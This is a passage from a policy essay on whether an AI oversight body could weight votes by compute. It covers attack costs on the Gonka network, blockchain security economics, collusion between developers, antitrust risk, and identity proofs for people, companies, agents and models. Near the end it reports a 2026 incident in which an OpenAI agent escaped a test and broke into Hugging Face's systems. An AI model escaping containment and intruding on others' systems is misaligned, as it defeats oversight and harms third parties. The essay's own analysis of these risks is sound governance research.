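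An attacker can also raise its share by disabling other hosts. In May 2026, somebody sent unusual requests to hosts running Kimi, and many of those hosts failed to qualify for the next epoch. The network's active weight fell sharply, so each remaining host had a larger share.

### Low turnout makes an attack cheaper

The network adopted the previous-epoch rule on the second attempt. Hosts first voted on it from September 30 to October 2, 2026, as part of a software upgrade bundled with $104,150 in payments to contributors. Nobody voted against the proposal, but it failed because it fell short of the 25% quorum. The organisers then put the upgrade and the payments to separate votes, and the upgrade passed within a week.

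Two other proposals had failed in the same way since August, both with no votes against. Hosts had already lowered the quorum to 25% in May. Gonka's *Proposals* gives the original figure as 33.4%.

A quorum stops a small attacker from passing a proposal when few others vote, but an attacker with enough weight can meet the quorum alone. If nobody else voted, 25% of all votes would be enough to pass a proposal. An attacker could get that share with about 620 H100s, half as many as the honest hosts have, for about $119,000. It would need two hosts, because it would have a third of the ordinary weight, just over the limit for one host. Before the previous-epoch rule took effect, the same attack would have cost about $60,000.

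The guardians would probably notice such a proposal and vote against it, which would raise the cost of the attack. But low turnout makes the network depend on the guardians, and therefore on the project team. If the attacker won, it could change the safeguards, because hosts can vote to replace the guardians or change most of the network's other rules. A higher quorum would make surprise attacks more expensive, but it would also have made the previous-epoch rule harder to adopt.

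### What a small network can show about frontier developers

Gonka shows that strangers can take daily measurements of the AI chips in use and turn them into votes without knowing who owns the chips. But a linear rule was not enough by itself. The network had to correct its measurements repeatedly, and its strongest protection against someone renting a majority of the computing power is a publicly identified project team.

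The rental figures do not apply to frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone has about 4 million H100-equivalents, roughly a thousand times Matveeva's count for all of Gonka. Nobody could rent a majority of the world's AI chips for two days, but a frontier developer could still rent enough to change the result of a close vote.

Like Pearl's proofs, Gonka's test is a poor guide to the ability to train frontier models, because it measures only how fast a server runs a trained model. Hosts can switch quickly from serving customers to taking the test because they use the same model for both. A developer would have to interrupt its training runs to take the test, and might reasonably object to doing so every day.

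Gonka's hosts also want their chips counted, because more weight earns them more rewards. They have no safety duties to avoid, so the network offers no evidence on whether its methods would find chips that a developer wanted to hide.

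## Dishonest majorities and cartels of separate companies

Renting a majority of Gonka's votes for two days would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Whether anyone would do it depends on what the votes are worth to an attacker and what the attacker would lose afterwards. The honest-majority premise is that the holders of most of the weight follow the rules, or lose by breaking them. Economists have examined this premise for blockchains, and their results are discouraging for a body that weights votes by AI chips.

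### What it costs to attack a blockchain

In 2018 the economist Eric Budish argued that attacking Bitcoin is far cheaper than the value of its mining hardware suggests, because an attacker needs the hardware only while the attack lasts. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, set out the argument in steps:

1. Let *c* be the cost of running one machine for the length of one block, counting electricity and interest on the purchase price. If all miners together earn *d* per block, new miners join until nobody makes a profit. At that point there are *N* machines, and *Nc* = *d*.
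2. An attacker needs *A* × *N* machines, where *A* is less than 2.
3. An attack that lasts *T* blocks therefore costs *A* × *N* × *c* × *T* = *A* × *d* × *T*, which is less than 2*dT*.

Suppose miners earn $250,000 per block. An attacker with 1.2 times as many machines as everyone else would spend $3 million over ten blocks and get part of that back in block rewards. The machines might be worth billions, but their price enters the calculation only through the interest.

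A blockchain therefore has to keep paying for its security. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) gives Budish's condition as *P* > *V*/*α*, where *P* is the reward per block, *V* is what an attacker could gain, and *α* is the net cost of an attack, measured in block rewards. If an attack costs ten block rewards and could bring in $10 million, the reward has to exceed $1 million per block. At about 144 blocks a day, Bitcoin would have to pay about $53 billion a year to deter a single $10 million theft. Doubling the possible gain would double the required budget.

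Knowing who the participants are may reduce costs. *Pravuil* (2021), a proposal for a blockchain that checks identities, cites research that extended Budish's model to permissioned chains, where somebody approves each participant. That research found lower costs for permissioned chains if the designers fix the block reward in advance.

A compute-weighted body would be in a worse position than Bitcoin. A Bitcoin attacker has to run machines that only mine, whereas AI developers buy chips to train and sell AI and get votes at no extra cost. Bitcoin can raise the cost of holding votes by raising its block reward, but the body can't do the same by paying its members more. If a safety rule would delay A's next model and cost it $2 billion, A can cast its 40 votes against the rule at no extra expense, so only consequences after the vote could deter it.

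### When can a system punish only the attacker?

Nakamoto expected a successful attack to destroy confidence in the currency, and with it the attacker's own wealth. Budish and his co-authors think the evidence for such price crashes is weak. They describe a newer argument based on mining hardware. Bitcoin miners now use chips that can compute only one hash function. After an attack, the other participants could make the attacker's machines useless by switching to a different hash function, but every honest miner's machines would become useless too.

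Budish and colleagues therefore ask when a blockchain can make an attack expensive for the attacker without harming honest participants. They call this property EAAC, for "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse". The attack they have in mind is one that makes honest participants accept conflicting versions of the ledger. The answer depends on how reliable the network is, whether honest participants are always online, and how much of the resource the attacker controls:

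| Messages | Honest participants | Attacker's share | Can any system punish the attacker alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive within a known time | Sometimes offline | Half or more | No |
| Sometimes delayed for an unknown time | Always online | A third or more | No |
| Arrive within a known time | Always online | Less than two thirds | Yes, with proof-of-stake and slashing |

In the first two cases, an attacker with a smaller share can't cause a conflict if the system is well designed. In the third, two thirds is the best possible limit for any system that keeps working when attackers control up to a third of the resource.

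In the proof of the first result, two groups, X and Y, have equal resources. X's members are dishonest. They ignore Y's messages, build their own version of the ledger as if Y had gone offline, and publish it later. Someone who arrives after that sees two versions and can't tell which group was lying. Any rule that punished X would also punish Y in the reverse case, where Y was lying and X was honest.

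The second result can be illustrated with three equal groups, where a dishonest group sits between two honest ones. It tells each honest group that the other has gone silent, which leads them to confirm conflicting payments. If messages between the honest groups take long enough, the dishonest group can sell everything it owns before anyone notices.

Slashing therefore requires proof of who cheated, and that proof must reach the honest participants before the cheater can withdraw its money. They must also agree on a new ledger that applies the penalty. Bitcoin can't do this because its software doesn't control the miners' machines. The first result rules out targeted punishment in any protocol that relies only on such outside resources, and AI chips are also an outside resource. Unlike a blockchain, an oversight body might be able to sue, but it would need to name a defendant and a rule that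 the defendant broke.

### What a developer would lose

| | Bitcoin | Ethereum | Compute-weighted body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of weight | Mining machines | Locked currency | AI chips |
| Other uses | Almost none | Owner can withdraw and sell it after a delay | Training and running AI |
| Value if the system fails | Close to nothing | Much lower | Unchanged, or higher |
| Can the system confiscate it? | No | Yes | Only through a contract or a court |

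AI chips hold their value whatever happens to an oversight body, because customers want the chips' output. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, and four years later companies were still paying to rent it by the year. Without the body, A could also run its chips free of safety duties.

A vote on AI safety rarely provides the proof that slashing needs. Suppose a proposed rule would require outside testing before any large model goes on sale, and A votes against it, saying the tests are unreliable. A may believe this and may be right, but it may also want to release its model before B does. The signed vote is the same whatever the motive, so a penalty for voting selfishly would in practice punish voting against the majority.

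The body still has at least three ways to penalise offences that leave evidence, such as declaring chips that don't exist, breaking a rule already in force, or taking an undisclosed payment for a vote.

**Deposits.** A member could lock up money and forfeit it if an independent panel found it guilty. To deter a member that cares only about money, the deposit times the chance of conviction has to exceed the gain. If A could gain $500 million from an offence and had a 10% chance of being convicted, the deposit would have to be above $5 billion. If each unit of compute is 1,000 H100s, this is several times what A's 40 units would cost. The deposit should be proportional to compute, so that splitting doesn't change the total. The body would also have to hold the deposit long enough for misconduct to come to light. Ethereum makes stakers wait before withdrawing for the same reason, but the effects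 of a bad vote on AI safety could take years to appear.

**Loss of allocation.** If the body shares out a pool of chips, it can refuse an offender its share. If 50 new units were divided proportionally, A would miss out on 20 of them, half as many as it already owns. This penalty works only while the body controls chips that A wants and can't easily buy elsewhere.

**Suspended votes.** Suspending a member's votes is dangerous partly because the other members lose nothing by it. Without A's 40 votes, 60 remain, and B could pass any proposal with the support of one other member, even E. If A can vote against the proposal, B needs both C and D. B therefore has a strong reason to find A guilty, so the members shouldn't judge each other's cases.

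### Giving votes to the companies under oversight

Ethereum's stakers own the currency they help protect. A compute-weighted body, by contrast, would give its votes to the companies it is supposed to restrain, and the most votes to the company that would lose the most from a strict rule.

The usual argument for weighting votes by compute is that developers would have to delay products and pay for tests. If that entitles them to votes, other people have a claim as well, because they would suffer most of the harm from a serious accident. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the risks as falling largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. Those people own no chips, so weighting by compute would give them no votes.

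Developers also know more than anyone else about their own systems, and a body without their knowledge could easily write useless rules. That is a good reason to hear from them, but a company can give evidence without having a vote. Outsiders may also be gaining some of this knowledge. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer admit independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They could supply much of the same knowledge without having a product to sell.

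A better argument is that developers can refuse to join. If a body's rules bind only its members and A stays out, the rules won't cover 40% of the compute in the example. A might join only if it gets a large share of the votes, much as the United States began with most of the votes in Intelsat. But this argument only justifies giving A enough votes to persuade it to join, which may be fewer than 40. The argument is also much weaker if governments can require membership for doing business or buying chips.

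However, voting in proportion to compute rewards developers for building more of it, which the body may need to slow down. A developer that builds another data centre gains votes it can use to oppose limits on data centres. Its rivals must then build more to keep their influence.

Even sincere developers have commercial interests in the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei himself thinks that a leading company has more power to pull others towards safer practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. A vote weighted by compute would leave each company to resolve such tensions for itself.

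Self-regulation is already common. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A compute-weighted body could go further by making its decisions binding, but the same kind of company would make them.

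### Two real companies with 55 votes

No member needs a fake identity to control the five-member body. A has 40 votes and C has 15, so together they can pass anything that needs a simple majority. A could also reach a majority with B (65) or D (52), but not with E (48). The other members can outvote A only if B, C and D all agree, which gives them 52 votes.

A split-proof rule can't prevent this, because C is a separate company with its own chips. A merge-proof rule, which blockchain papers call "collusion-proof", doesn't help either, because it covers pooling a resource under one name and not an agreement between two names to act together.

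More generally, any rule that depends only on how much compute each member holds must give A and C the same votes whether or not they are conspiring, because its inputs are the same in both cases. A deal leaves their combined weight at 55 (40 plus 15), but it gives them far more control over results decided by simple majority, because their votes then always go the same way instead of sometimes differing.

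The body also cannot forbid A and C to vote alike, because members of any voting body form majorities, and two companies may both support a rule because it is a good one. The problem is that C may vote as A directs instead of deciding for itself. Even a perfect identity check would not detect this, because it would correctly show that A and C have different owners.

### How one member can get another's vote

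The simplest way for a company to win a vote is to pay another company to change sides. Suppose companies B, C, D and E, which together have 60 votes, support a testing rule, and the rule fails if any one of B, C or D changes sides. Company A would gain $200 million if the rule failed, while B, C and D would each lose $50 million. One might expect each of the three to demand at least $50 million for its vote.

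But D might sell for far less. If D believes there is a 90% chance that A has already bought B or C, it will think its own vote has only a 10% chance of changing the result. It would then expect selling to cost it $5 million on average, so it should accept $6 million. A can make the same claim to B and C. If all three believe it, A pays $18 million to gain $200 million, and the three sellers lose $150 million between them.

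Budish and his co-authors describe the same problem on blockchains, citing work by Deb and colleagues. Without slashing, that work shows, rational participants may take small bribes to join an attack that ruins them all, because the bribe depends only on what each participant does while the damage falls on everyone. Slashing would force a briber to pay much more, since each participant who joined would lose its own deposit. A penalty for selling votes could have the same effect in a compute-weighted body, but only if someone could prove the sale.

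Proof would be difficult because A could compensate C with something other than money. A could offer C discounted computing power or early access to a new model, both of which are normal business. They could also trade votes, with C opposing the testing rule and A supporting C's request for a larger share of the common pool. Legislators routinely make such trades, which often help a group with different priorities reach agreement but may harm people outside the trade.

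Many AI companies also depend on each other already. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips from cloud companies. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic. All three also sell computing power to the developers they have backed.

Suppose, for example, that C rents its 15 units from A. If the body credits chips to their owners, A has 55 votes and needs nobody's help. If it credits them to tenants, C has 15 votes, but A can decide not to renew the lease. C would then have no votes until it found other chips, which could take months in a tight market. A doesn't have to threaten this, because C's managers know when the lease ends.

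Investment creates a weaker tie. If A owns 30% of C's shares, a decision that earns C $100 million is worth about $30 million to A, so the two will often want the same result without discussing it. A can also depend on C, since it would lose a customer and an investment if C failed. A developer with two large, competing suppliers is in a better position than one with a single supplier. Such ties are a reason to look more closely at how two members vote, but they don't show that one controls the other.

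### The lawsuit over slowing down

A 2026 lawsuit shows how hard it is to tell a cartel from responsible cooperation. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California.

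The subscribers allege an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They complain that rivals agreed to slow down together. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They also don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an exemption from antitrust law.

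An essay followed by public replies can be a policy debate, or it can be an offer to coordinate that three companies accept. The companies' motives don't settle which it is, because they could sincerely fear an accident and still benefit from less competition. A slowdown that gives safety researchers more time also keeps the leading companies ahead for longer.

Felstead explains why a more effective agreement would carry more legal risk. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements as illegal whatever the reasons for them, and a deal between competitors to limit output is a standard example. An agreement to pause AI development could count as such a deal.

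Felstead compares versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, the legal risk is low, but so is the chance that all of them will stop. If they sign a formal agreement, the risk is high. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the risk is in between, because one company's failed test still restricts another company's output. The features that make a pause work, such as commitments, notifications, checks and penalties, are also evidence that an agreement exists.

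A compute-weighted body would have all of these features. Its members would commit to accept the result of a vote, declare their chips, submit to checks and lose a deposit if they broke the rules. If the body were a private club of developers, a vote to limit training runs could itself be the forbidden agreement.

Safety would not necessarily be a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that bidding against each other on price would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but that company lawyers would still have good reason to advise against a pause.

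Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. It is less clear that such a law would protect a body in which the developers themselves vote on the thresholds, since it would then enforce whatever the competitors had agreed.

### Who should decide what coordination is allowed?

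In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepted that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that companies need not wait for an exemption before starting work. Senators had already tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

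Supporters of clearer rules say that uncertainty about antitrust law blocks even harmless cooperation. An article in Just Security describes company lawyers stopping researchers from contacting their counterparts at other companies about security problems. In December 2024, US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, as the American Action Forum notes, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones. In its response, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) called for safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, meaning defined kinds of cooperation that companies could undertake without fear of prosecution.

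Critics suspect the companies' motives. The Trump administration called their request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", meaning that they wanted to protect themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the exemption request a ruse.

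Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, for example through letters in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another objected to letting antitrust agencies weigh safety against competition, arguing that they lack both the authority and the expertise.

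A letter of this kind deals with a specific plan from named companies, which makes it a practical way to separate acceptable cooperation from collusion. But it depends on people who can question the companies and judge their reasons. If A and C both voted in a compute-weighted body for a six-month limit on training, the vote totals would not show whether they feared an accident or wanted to keep B from catching up.

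### Which voting structures would help?

If the body can't reliably recognise a cartel, it can at least make control harder to obtain. The table shows what A and C could do in the five-member body under different rules:

| Rule | Can A and C pass a proposal? | Can A and C block one? | Can A alone block one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two-thirds majority | No | Yes | Yes |
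| Secret ballot, simple majority | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simple majority, plus approval by a non-developer chamber | No | Yes | No |
| Simple majority, with 30 extra votes for non-developers | No | No | No |

**Supermajorities.** Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal needs 67 votes, so A and B together fall short with 65. But the four members other than A have only 60, so A gains a veto that it didn't have under a simple majority. The two-thirds rule is therefore a poor choice if the body has to pass new rules to restrain A. The body could instead forbid large training runs by default and require two thirds to approve each one. A would then need allies to start a run, but it could also block B's runs to protect its lead.

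**Secret ballots.** Hiding individual votes makes buying them riskier, because the buyer can't see whether the seller kept its promise. But in a small body with unequal weights, publishing the total can reveal how members voted. If a proposal gets 55 votes, its supporters must be A and C. The five members can vote in 32 different ways, and 24 of these produce a unique total. A also knows its own vote, so it can always work out the others from the total.

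The body could announce only whether a proposal passed. A could still offer to pay C if the testing rule failed, without needing to see C's vote. Secrecy also wouldn't change the interests of a member that depends on A for its chips, and the public would find it harder to notice that two members always vote together. A sealed record that only an independent auditor can open would make such voting easier to detect.

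**Separate chambers.** Proposals could require approval from both the developers, voting by compute, and a second chamber that represents governments or the public. A and C could no longer pass a rule that suited only them, but they could still block any rule in the developers' chamber. To prevent this, the second chamber would need the power to override the developers, perhaps with the votes of two thirds of its members. Developers might then refuse to join unless governments could compel them.

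**Seats for non-developers.** Outsiders could instead vote alongside the developers. Thirty extra votes would bring the total to 130, so a majority would need 66. A and C, with 55, couldn't pass a rule alone. They couldn't block one either if the outsiders joined B, D and E, who would together have 75 votes. A and B would have 65, enough to block a proposal but not to pass one alone.

This arrangement is better than a supermajority because it limits large developers without giving any of them a veto. The outsiders would hold 23% of the votes, about the same share as the project team's guardians hold on Gonka. Unlike the guardians, they shouldn't all answer to the same organisation.

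A and C could also target the new seats, since they would need only 11 of the 30 outside votes for a majority. They could try to win over representatives with research grants or the promise of a job, or set up and fund organisations that appear to represent the public. If the seats went to any group that applied, a developer could fill them through a dozen friendly charities, which is another Sybil attack. Other members' chips would not prevent this, so the body would have to check who funds and directs each group.

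## What a proof of identity establishes for keys, chips, people, companies and models

Checking who stands behind a charity or an AI company involves several questions that the word "identity" runs together:

1. Does the party exist?
2. Is it the same party as before?
3. Has it registered only once?
4. Who controls it?
5. Does it decide for itself?

A proof can settle one of these and leave the rest open:

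| Proof | Exists? | Same as before? | Registered only once? | Who controls it? | Decides for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | A key does | Same key, perhaps a new holder | No | No | No |
| Chip attestation | A genuine chip does | Same chip | The chip, not its owner | No | No |
| Personhood credential | A human does | Usually the same human | The human, once per issuer | No | No |
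| Company register | A company does | Same company, perhaps new owners | The company, not its owner | Sometimes names the owners | No |
| Agent identifier | An agent does | Same identifier, perhaps a new model | No | Names an owner, if the records are good | No |
| Model fingerprint | A model does | Probably the same ancestry | No | No | No |

The last column is the same throughout because independence depends on how a party reaches its decisions, which none of these proofs examines.

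### Keys, chips and company registers

A signature shows that whoever cast today's vote has the key that A registered last year, but A may have since shared that key with a contractor or sold it.

In *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020), Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues separate two requirements that people often confuse: that no two people share an identifier, and that no person has more than one. Keys meet the first because two people will practically never generate the same large random number. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) prefers cryptographic identifiers for AI agents partly because they guarantee "global uniqueness" in this sense. But a fair vote depends on the second requirement, which keys don't meet.

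Attestation lets the body credit each chip only once, unless someone has extracted the chip's key. A linear weight rule needs little more, but a cap, a veto or a guaranteed seat depends on how many parties control the chips. If each unit of compute is 1,000 H100s, A could produce 40,000 valid signatures from different chips, though A controls them all. Attestation may also show which program a chip is running, but not who chose the program.

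A company register shows that a company exists, and usually that it is the same company as last year even if every shareholder has changed. It may not identify those shareholders. In Wyoming, for instance, the founding document of a limited liability company only has to give its name and details of the agent who receives its legal papers, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026).

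### Credentials for human beings

A personhood credential lets a website check that a user is a real person who hasn't already signed up, without learning who the person is. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe how a system of this kind would work:

1. A person enrols with an issuer. This could be a government that offers one credential to each holder of a tax number. The issuer checks that it hasn't given this person a credential before.
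2. The person stores the credential on a phone or computer.
3. When a website asks for it, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof that the user has a valid credential. The website sees only a pseudonym, and every website sees a different one.
4. If the person tries to open a second account on the same website, the website can tell that somebody has already used the credential there.
5. The credential expires after a while, or the holder has to confirm periodically that they still have it. This makes stolen and borrowed credentials less useful.

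The issuer never learns where people use their credentials. Two websites can't tell from the credentials that they share a user, even if they compare records with each other and with the issuer.

Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, so that no single organisation can dictate terms. With three issuers, one person could get three credentials. That would do little harm on a social network, where the aim is to stop people from running thousands of accounts, but in a body with five votes it would give that person a majority.

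Personhood credentials can be used to count human beings, but not developers. If every member company had to name a representative with a credential, a company with five subsidiaries could name a different employee for each, and all five credentials would be genuine. The rule might also turn away honest members, such as two unrelated companies that name the same lawyer as their representative. Giving one vote to every credential holder would favour whichever company had the most staff. The credentials would also hide who employs each person, which is what the governance body most needs to know.

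Adler and colleagues point out that hardware keys for logging in to websites are not scarce enough to show that their holders are different people.

Personhood credentials would be more useful for seats that represent the public. If citizens elected some of the outside members, the credentials would prevent a developer from voting as thousands of invented citizens, but it could still pay real citizens for the use of their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where humans pass the check and then hand their accounts to bots, to appear wherever people can secretly lend their credentials.

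### How operators took over accounts on Idena

Something similar happened on Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019 that aimed to give every verified person one vote and an equal reward. *Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, covers Idena until May 2022.

Every one to three weeks, all participants had to log in at the same moment and solve six picture puzzles in two minutes. Each puzzle was a set of photos that made sense as a story in one order but not in another. Bots could not pass the test during the study period. Because everyone took it at once, as Douceur's result requires, hardly any human could pass under two names.

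Idena also made accounts hard to sell. A fifth of each account's earnings stayed locked until someone with the key withdrew them, which ended the account's verified status. A buyer therefore risked paying for an account that the seller, who still knew the key, would immediately empty.

Operators paid people to keep taking the test rather than buying their accounts, and controlled the keys themselves. An account typically earned between $2 and $14 per round. According to the study, median hourly wages were $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, where two of the largest operators were based, so an operator could pay local wages and keep most of the reward. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about recruiting more than 500 people. Some participants used altered software that hid their keys from them.

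At first these groups were hard to see, because every account ran its own machine. In March 2021, Idena began to let accounts join a declared pool, which needed only one machine and had only one vote. Idena hoped to bring the groups into the open and to let operators do the technical work without having their members' keys. Pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of all accounts in June 2021 to 61% in May 2022. By then, the approximate shares were:

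| | Accounts | Rewards | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on their own | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| Small pools | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Pools with more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% | 2% |

Ohlhaver and colleagues then looked at the 31 pools that had ever exceeded 100 accounts. In all of them, accounts acted at the same time or in sequence and sent their earnings to the same place, which suggested that an outsider held the keys. Payments between pools showed that some had the same operator, so the 31 pools belonged to 23 entities. These entities made up less than 0.6% of the network's distinct participants but controlled at least 40% of the accounts and about 48% of the rewards. The three largest had 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards.

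The operators didn't get a matching share of the votes, because each pool had only one vote. If every account had kept its vote, the 23 entities would have had at least 40% of the votes. An operator could have taken its accounts out of the pool and recovered their votes after three rounds, but the study found no case of this. Operators apparently cared more about saving money on machines. A compute-weighted body can't rely on developers having the same preference, since a developer might think more votes are well worth some extra paperwork.

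The evidence that operators had the keys is stronger than the evidence about what the account holders understood. Some people may have knowingly handed over their keys to avoid the technical work. The study infers that most did not, partly because nobody advertised such a service or complained about a broken agreement. The operators of about 14% of the accounts confirmed that they paid people to take the test. Nikulin, who founded Idena, and Berman both hold its currency, although the findings are unfavorable to the network.

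Idena had therefore largely achieved uniqueness but not independence. A developer would have an easier time than Idena's operators because it would not need to recruit strangers. A subsidiary's directors usually do what the parent company wants, and the parent can replace them if they don't.

### Why AI systems are hard to count

A developer can copy a model, fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose) or distil it (train another model on its outputs). The developer can also run the model as thousands of agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. "The same model" could mean the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), weights derived from a common ancestor, or similar behaviour.

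Arbel and colleagues imagine a Claude assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. It works with models from other companies, and one of the systems breaks the law. The story could involve one Claude or eighteen, depending on whether one counts models or running copies.

An AI system can have a thin or a thick identity. Thin identity connects what the system does to a responsible human. Thick identity separates AI agents from each other according to their goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved. A compute-weighted body mostly needs thin identity, because companies hold the votes. It would need something closer to thick identity if companies let AI agents decide how to vote.

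Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why thick identity is difficult:

- Agents work in swarms.
- Models from different companies cooperate.
- Developers can replace an agent's weights and instructions bit by bit.
- Some agents exist for minutes and others for years.
- A copy may inherit only part of the original's memory.
- Outsiders have to guess an agent's goals from its behaviour.

They use human twins, Anna and Betty, to illustrate why goals matter. If each twin is satisfied as long as either succeeds, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as one. The same applies to A's subsidiaries. If the body suspends one of them for lying about its chips and A gets the profit from the others, A loses only a fraction of its votes.

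One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate. The AI systems in charge would have reason to share the certificate only with others that had the same goals, because anyone with access could waste the company's money and compute. Over time, each A-corp should therefore come to act like a single agent, though nobody has yet tested this prediction on real A-corps. A compute-weighted body could use the register of owners sooner, but it would still have to group together A-corps that had the same owner.

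### Tracing an agent to an account

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving every agent a unique identifier and credentials that expire, cover only specified actions and can't be transferred to another agent. Companies would also recheck an agent whenever its underlying model changed. Others could then find out which agent took an action and on whose behalf.

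An identifier shows who is responsible for an agent's actions only if records link those actions to a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three ways this link can be missing even when investigators find the right agent. Several people may share the account it uses, the agent may serve several people without recording whose task it was doing, or the company may never have linked the agent to a person. The same framework says mature technical standards can already close these gaps. But in late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale.

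*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace an agent that doesn't identify itself to an account with the company that hosts its language model. An investigator puts a distinctive string, such as an invented reference code, into a message or web page that the agent will read. The agent passes the text to its model, and the company searches a short period of its logs for the string. A match reveals the account. If the operator might rewrite incoming text to remove such strings, the investigator can instead use a distinctive combination of topic and tone, which the agent needs to respond sensibly.

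They cite a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in its test, but nobody connected the two until the investigations were combined.

This method identifies an account but not who controls it. A developer with ten subsidiaries could have ten accounts. The method also doesn't cover agents whose operators run the models on their own machines, as a frontier developer can.

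### Fingerprinting a model

A model fingerprint is a pattern in a model's behaviour that its descendants tend to inherit. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, take theirs from multiple-choice questions:

1. They ask the original model 3,000 questions and look for wrong answers, since unrelated models often agree on right ones.
2. They keep the wrong answers that the model gives confidently, whatever the order of the options, and that an unrelated model rarely gives.
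3. They put the best 40 questions to the suspect model and count how often it makes the same mistakes.

In one example, a descendant of the original model gave the same answer as the original to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so for 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the method recognised 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly identified 1% of the unrelated pairs as related.

A 1% error rate is a problem with many models to compare. Testing 100 models against each other involves 4,950 pairs. If 50 of these were related, the method would find about 44 of them and wrongly match about 49 others. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the method as the only basis for enforcement. They also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test, but a developer could train its model to answer such questions differently.

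Results also vary widely between tests. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reported that its method had a high detection rate and almost no false matches across about 700 suspect models. When Zhang and colleagues ran that method on their own set, it found only 7.1% of the related pairs at the same 1% error rate. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) likewise found that methods based on output similarity are not always reliable for judging whether two models are "independent". In this literature, two models are independent if neither derives from the other, whether or not their owners are independent.

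Distillation needs a separate test, because a student can learn from a teacher's outputs without inheriting its weights. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) treats finding the teacher and finding the ancestor as different problems. A model can have both, as when DeepSeek trained some of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of its own R1 model, making Qwen the ancestor and R1 the teacher.

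*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen et al., 2026) tries to identify a model's teacher, the model whose outputs it was trained on, by measuring how much more probability the student assigns to each candidate's outputs than an earlier version of the student did. In controlled experiments with 19 students and four possible teachers, this method identified the right teacher every time. Without the earlier version for comparison, it did so in under a third of cases when the teacher was a Llama model, and never when the teacher was one of the other two.

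In the experiments, each student model had a single teacher. Rawat and colleagues describe the ancestry of current models as already heavily entangled, and they had trouble finding pairs that were certainly unrelated. If a compute-weighted body merged all members whose models had learned from each other, it might have few members left.

### Two companies with one open-weight model

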